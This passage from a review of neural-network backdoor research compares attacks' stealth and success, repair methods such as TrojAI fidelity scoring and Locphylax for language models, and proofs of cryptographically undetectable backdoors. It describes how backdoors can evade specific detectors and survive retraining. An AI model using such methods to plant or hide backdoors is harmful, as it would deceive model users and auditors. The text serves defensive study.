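| Small patch (*BadNets*) | 99.97% | 38.85% | 0.98 | 2.37 |
| Labels that look correct | 98.10% | 9.88% | 0.99 | 2.72 |
| Activations kept close to clean ones | 83.38% | 7.69% | 0.67 | 2.86 |
| Trigger mixed from ordinary features | 86.69% | 45.92% | 1.00 | 17.37 |
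| Different trigger for each image | 98.09% | 20.13% | 1.00 | 5.96 |
| The paper's own attack | 99.85% | 79.07% | 0.37 | 3.13 |

The middle four attacks were designed to avoid human inspection or a particular kind of detector. Only the one that keeps activations close to clean ones reduced the distance much, and it was also the least reliable. Two others need triggers that change the image far more than a small patch does. Each gain in secrecy therefore made the attack less successful or its trigger more visible.

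The last row is an exception because it combines a high success rate with the smallest distance. This suggests that the trade-offs in the other rows reflect how those attacks were designed rather than a general law. The paper reports that detectability rises with distance, but its own attack was designed to minimise this distance, so the figure of 0.37 is not independent evidence that the attack is hard to find. The estimates of κ also rely on a generative network to estimate which images are likely, and that estimate is hard to check.

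### Spare capacity

A backdoor has to fit into a network that is already busy with its ordinary task. NIST tested whether a backdoored network uses more of its capacity than a clean one, in a browser program that trains small networks to separate orange dots from blue ones. A neuron counts as on if its output is positive and off otherwise, so a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible states. For each class of dots, the program computes

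inefficiency = log₂(number of states / number of classes) − entropy of the states used

Three neurons have eight possible states, so with two classes, an even share is four states per class. A class that always produces the same state has an inefficiency of 2, one that uses two states equally often has 1, and one that uses four equally often has 0.

One experiment compared networks of six layers with eight neurons each, trained with and without a backdoor. On one pattern of dots, the backdoor lowered the inefficiency for one class by at least 0.45 and raised it for the other by at least 0.70. When the region of backdoored dots was 2.25 times as large, these changes were 2.2 to 2.4 times as large, so the trace grew roughly in proportion to the size of the backdoor.

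This only weakly supports a practical detector. When the same network was retrained from different starting weights, the measure varied with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46, as much as the smaller of the two changes. On a harder pattern of interlocking spirals, with backdoored dots in both classes, some changes were only about 0.03. The test also needs a clean network of the same design for comparison.

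Reese and colleagues conclude from the programme as a whole that backdoors were easiest to hide in oversized networks doing simple tasks. This agrees with the ICSI team's finding that weight statistics are less effective at detecting backdoors in larger models. Lukas and Kerschbaum found the opposite with trigger inversion, which detected attacks on ImageNet and on CLIP, a large OpenAI model that matches images with text, more easily than attacks on CIFAR-10. Both results can be right, because a large network can spread a backdoor thinly over its weights and still respond strongly to the trigger.

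### Hiding and surviving repair

Defenders sometimes retrain a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, in which case an undetected backdoor is useful only if it survives the retraining. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that attackers who only poison data can't easily make a backdoor both durable and hard to detect, because heavier poisoning makes it more durable but also easier to detect.

One repair method fine-tunes the model on a small set of trusted images. It keeps the weights close to their original values but pushes the activations for each class away from their original positions. The trusted images contain no triggers, so the activations for triggered images should move less and lose their association with the target label.

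The researchers stopped each repair once clean accuracy had fallen by 2 percentage points, and counted a backdoor as repaired if its success rate was then 5% or less. The 2% in their main result is therefore a limit they set, not a measured loss of accuracy. Within that limit, they repaired the backdoors from all six standard attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data, or 500 images, and from all six on ImageNet with 2.5%, or about 32,000 images.

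As expected, removing a backdoor lowered accuracy more when more images had been poisoned. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 1 point when removing a backdoor planted with 10 images and by nearly 2 points when removing one planted with 2,000. On ImageNet with 1% trusted data, the repair method worked against two weaker versions of a clean-label attack but not against the version with the most poison.

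The pattern is less clear across different attacks. This table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 1% trusted data. Each repair was run once.

| Attack | Detector's AUC | Success before repair | After their method | After fine-tuning with weight decay | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 0.76 | 100% | 3% | 13% | 69% |
| Adaptive blend | 0.65 | 94% | 0% | 45% | 100% |
| Adaptive patch | 0.73 | 100% | 0% | 12% | 100% |
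| Adversarial trigger | 0.68 | 98% | 1% | 64% | 95% |
| Reflections | 0.70 | 38% | 3% | 6% | 29% |
| Image warping | 0.65 | 29% | 4% | 14% | 14% |

The two attacks that best survived ordinary fine-tuning were among the harder ones to detect, which is the reverse of the proposed trade-off. The differences in AUC are small and could be due to chance. Still, whether discreet backdoors are fragile clearly depends on the repair method, since fine-pruning barely affected most of them.

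On ImageNet with 1% trusted data, the results fit the argument better. The three attacks that kept a success rate of at least 20% after repair all had an AUC of 0.95 or higher. The adversarial trigger had an AUC of only 0.55, and repair cut its success rate to 7%.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed two attacks with their own defences in mind, and neither defence setting removed them within the 2-point limit, even with 5% trusted data. The attack that used only poisoned data kept a success rate of at least 35% but was easy to detect. The attack that controlled the training kept at least 75%, with a detection AUC of at most 0.66. The trade-off therefore largely disappeared when the attacker could do more than poison the data.

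Repair was harder on CLIP. With 1% trusted data, most backdoors survived when repair was allowed to lower accuracy by no more than 2 points, and fully removing some of them lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. The detector still found these backdoors reliably, so the defender could at least reject the model.

Peng and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that most defences are vulnerable to low poison rates or to triggers designed with the defence in mind. If so, a low poison rate doesn't always make a backdoor easier to remove. *Pick your Poison* tested the effect of the poison rate mainly with its own repair method, so the result may not carry over to other methods.

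### What removal costs

A repair that leaves the backdoor in place is useless, and so is one that ruins the model. TrojAI combined the two concerns in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (success before − success after) / success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 93%. The first factor is 0.90 and the second is 0.979, so the fidelity is their product, 0.88. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but lowered accuracy to 83.7% would get the same score. A user might prefer the second repair if a single failure could be catastrophic, or the first if they need consistently accurate answers.

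For clean models the programme sets the first factor to 1, so only lost accuracy can lower the score. This inflates average scores. In a collection that is half clean, a defender who does nothing scores 0.50. In TrojAI's image round, a simple method that pruned weights scored 0.52.

SRI's methods did much better in that round. They compare the activations for a new input with those for 300 reference images, and either reject the input or correct its activations. Rejection scored 0.79. Correction left an attack success rate of 7%, with clean accuracies of 96% on backdoored models and 98% on clean ones. Reese and colleagues give correction's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The formula gives 0.94 if the models started out near 100% on both measures. These methods protect the model in use but leave the backdoor in its weights. They also had to be trained on 288 other models,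 half of them backdoored.

Backdoors were harder to remove from language models. The best entry on TrojAI's leaderboard in December 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66%. Its models scored 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another entry cut the attack success rate to 41%, but its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options.

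Several methods try to avoid this choice by damaging the model and then restoring it. One from TrojAI retrains the model on clean data with random labels to erase both the ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the ordinary task with a few correct labels. Peng and colleagues copy the suspect model with its neurons reordered, then use clean data to train a curved path of models between the two. Models near the middle do badly on triggered inputs but still work on clean ones. Training a second path between one of these models and the original recovers accuracy. Peng and colleagues report results on image classifiers comparable to the best existing methods, including at low poison rates.

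*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent figures for removing backdoors from language models. Its method, Locphylax, plants additional backdoors with known triggers in the suspect model. The researchers observed that the unknown backdoor and the new ones then cluster in the model's internal representations, so fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original.

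An average attack success rate of 4.41% could mean that every backdoor still works about once in 23 attempts, which would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts. It could also mean that 19 out of 20 backdoors have disappeared and one still works 88% of the time. Researchers can tell these cases apart because they know the triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how often a backdoor still works.

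For this reason, Locphylax doesn't overturn the conclusion of Reese and colleagues that complete removal of backdoors is unsolved. They write that mitigation can reduce the threat but that no current method guarantees a clean model.

### Hiding from one kind of detector

An attack that evades one detector may still be detectable by another. Qi, Xie and colleagues designed the adaptive blend and adaptive patch attacks to evade detectors that look for separate groups of activations. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested both attacks with trigger inversion, which doesn't depend on that separation. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.65 for adaptive blend and 0.73 for adaptive patch, both below the 0.76 for an ordinary patch. On ImageNet, the AUCs were 0.95 and 1.00, against 0.97 for the ordinary patch.

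Hiding from activation detectors also weakened these attacks on ImageNet. With 4,000 poisoned images each, they succeeded 56% and 75% of the time, compared with 97% for the patch. On CIFAR-10, their success rate fell little or not at all.

Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning takes less computation than training a model from scratch, but TrojAI found that it makes the backdoor easier to detect from the weights. Trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch, so an attacker who trains from scratch removes the evidence that fine-tuning leaves in the weights but can still be detected by trigger inversion.

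An attacker can evade some detectors while giving up almost nothing. One example is Khilar's weight-based detector, which examines only a by-product of the backdoor. Other detectors test whether some trigger changes the model's answers, which is closer to the backdoor's purpose, so hiding from them seems more likely to weaken the backdoor.

Combining detectors should make backdoors harder to hide. Reese and colleagues found that combinations of several teams' detectors did better than combinations of one team's, presumably because different teams' detectors make different mistakes. Combining detectors improved results on the test models, but the gains were less consistent on the holdout models. The detectors were also very sensitive to a model's training settings, its accuracy and the properties of the trigger, so a combination tuned to one collection of models may not work on another.

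### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these trade-offs concern particular attacks and detectors, and better attacks or detectors could change them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls the training can plant backdoors that escape every efficient detector, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. An efficient detector is one whose running time grows no faster than a power of the size of the problem.

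Their most general result covers defenders who can only submit inputs and see the classifier's answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier behaves like the original unless part of the input is a valid signature, in which case it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Without the key, finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would mean forging a signature. The result therefore holds for any classifier if secure signatures exist, which they do if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

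No accuracy test would reveal a backdoor triggered by a valid signature, because a tester would never come across such a signature by chance. Someone who reads the model's definition could still find the part that checks signatures.

Their second result covers defenders who can see every weight and all the training data, but only for simple models. The main example is a classifier built from random Fourier features. It passes the input through a layer of randomly chosen waves, and training sets only how much each wave counts towards the answer:

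score = Σ aᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution, picks each bᵢ at random, and then learns the aᵢ from data. The attacker keeps the same data and training algorithm and changes only the random numbers in the gᵢ, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden regularity along one secret direction. A small change to the input along this direction flips the model's answer.

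Finding the regularity would mean solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because an efficient solution would lead to efficient quantum algorithms for hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The paper gives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, based on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

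Such an attacker can plant a backdoor with about as much computation as honest training takes. No efficient test can then measure a loss of accuracy, and no efficient detector does meaningfully better than guessing. A hidden backdoor therefore does not necessarily require much extra computation or reduce accuracy.

### Defence without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can find. Its methods use structure in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

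The simplest case is a task whose correct answers follow a linear function, such as f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂. Suppose the input (1, 1) contains a trigger, so the model outputs 100 instead of 5. The defender picks a random shift, say (4, −2), and queries the model on the shifted input (5, −1) and the shift itself instead of on (1, 1). The outputs are 13 and 8, and their difference is 5, the correct answer. A backdoor that affects only a small share of inputs is unlikely to affect either random query, and repeating this with other shifts makes an error even less likely.

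The paper extends this idea to functions close to a polynomial. It also gives a method that replaces the whole model when a few simple wave patterns account for much of the correct labelling. All the methods use only the model's answers, but the person applying them must know what kind of structure the task has. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a photograph shows a stop sign.

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when a defender can recognise the trigger itself. In their game, the attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, then changes the function's output on the trigger while leaving its output on almost all other inputs the same. The defender sees the changed function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

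If the defender can efficiently learn functions of this kind from examples, they can defend against the attack. They label random inputs with the suspect function, train a new model on them and compare the two answers on the input they want to check. The random inputs almost never include the trigger, so the new model is likely to give the answer the function would have given without the backdoor.

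If computing power is unlimited, defence is possible when the share of inputs that the backdoor affects is small compared with 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that Manoj and Blum use. For a class of functions with V = 1,000, defence would be possible against a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, but might not be against one that affects one in a thousand.

Limits on computation change the result. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a strong cryptographic tool that would hide how a program works without changing what it does. If it exists, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. However, the paper gives an efficient defence for decision trees of moderate size under uniformly random inputs. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn such trees, so defence can be easier than learning.

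The positive results depend on the trigger being random. Otherwise, the attacker could choose one on which the backdoored function looked just like an honest one, and the defender would have no way to tell them apart. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the results don't transfer directly to them.

None of the undetectability proofs covers a backdoor planted only by poisoning. They rely on an attacker who can add a signature check or choose the network's random numbers, while someone who only supplies data has to accept whatever weights the victim's training produces. There is no reason to expect gradient descent to make a backdoor's traces as hard to find as a cryptographic secret, and the detectors that worked in TrojAI confirm that these traces are often easy to find.

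No theorem guarantees that a poisoned model must be detectable, and the attack with five CIFAR-10 images nearly evaded one good detector without any cryptography. The proofs matter most to buyers of finished models from suppliers they don't trust, because those suppliers can do everything the proofs require. These buyers can't rely on tests of the model alone, so they have more reason to ask for evidence of how it was trained, including where the random numbers came from.
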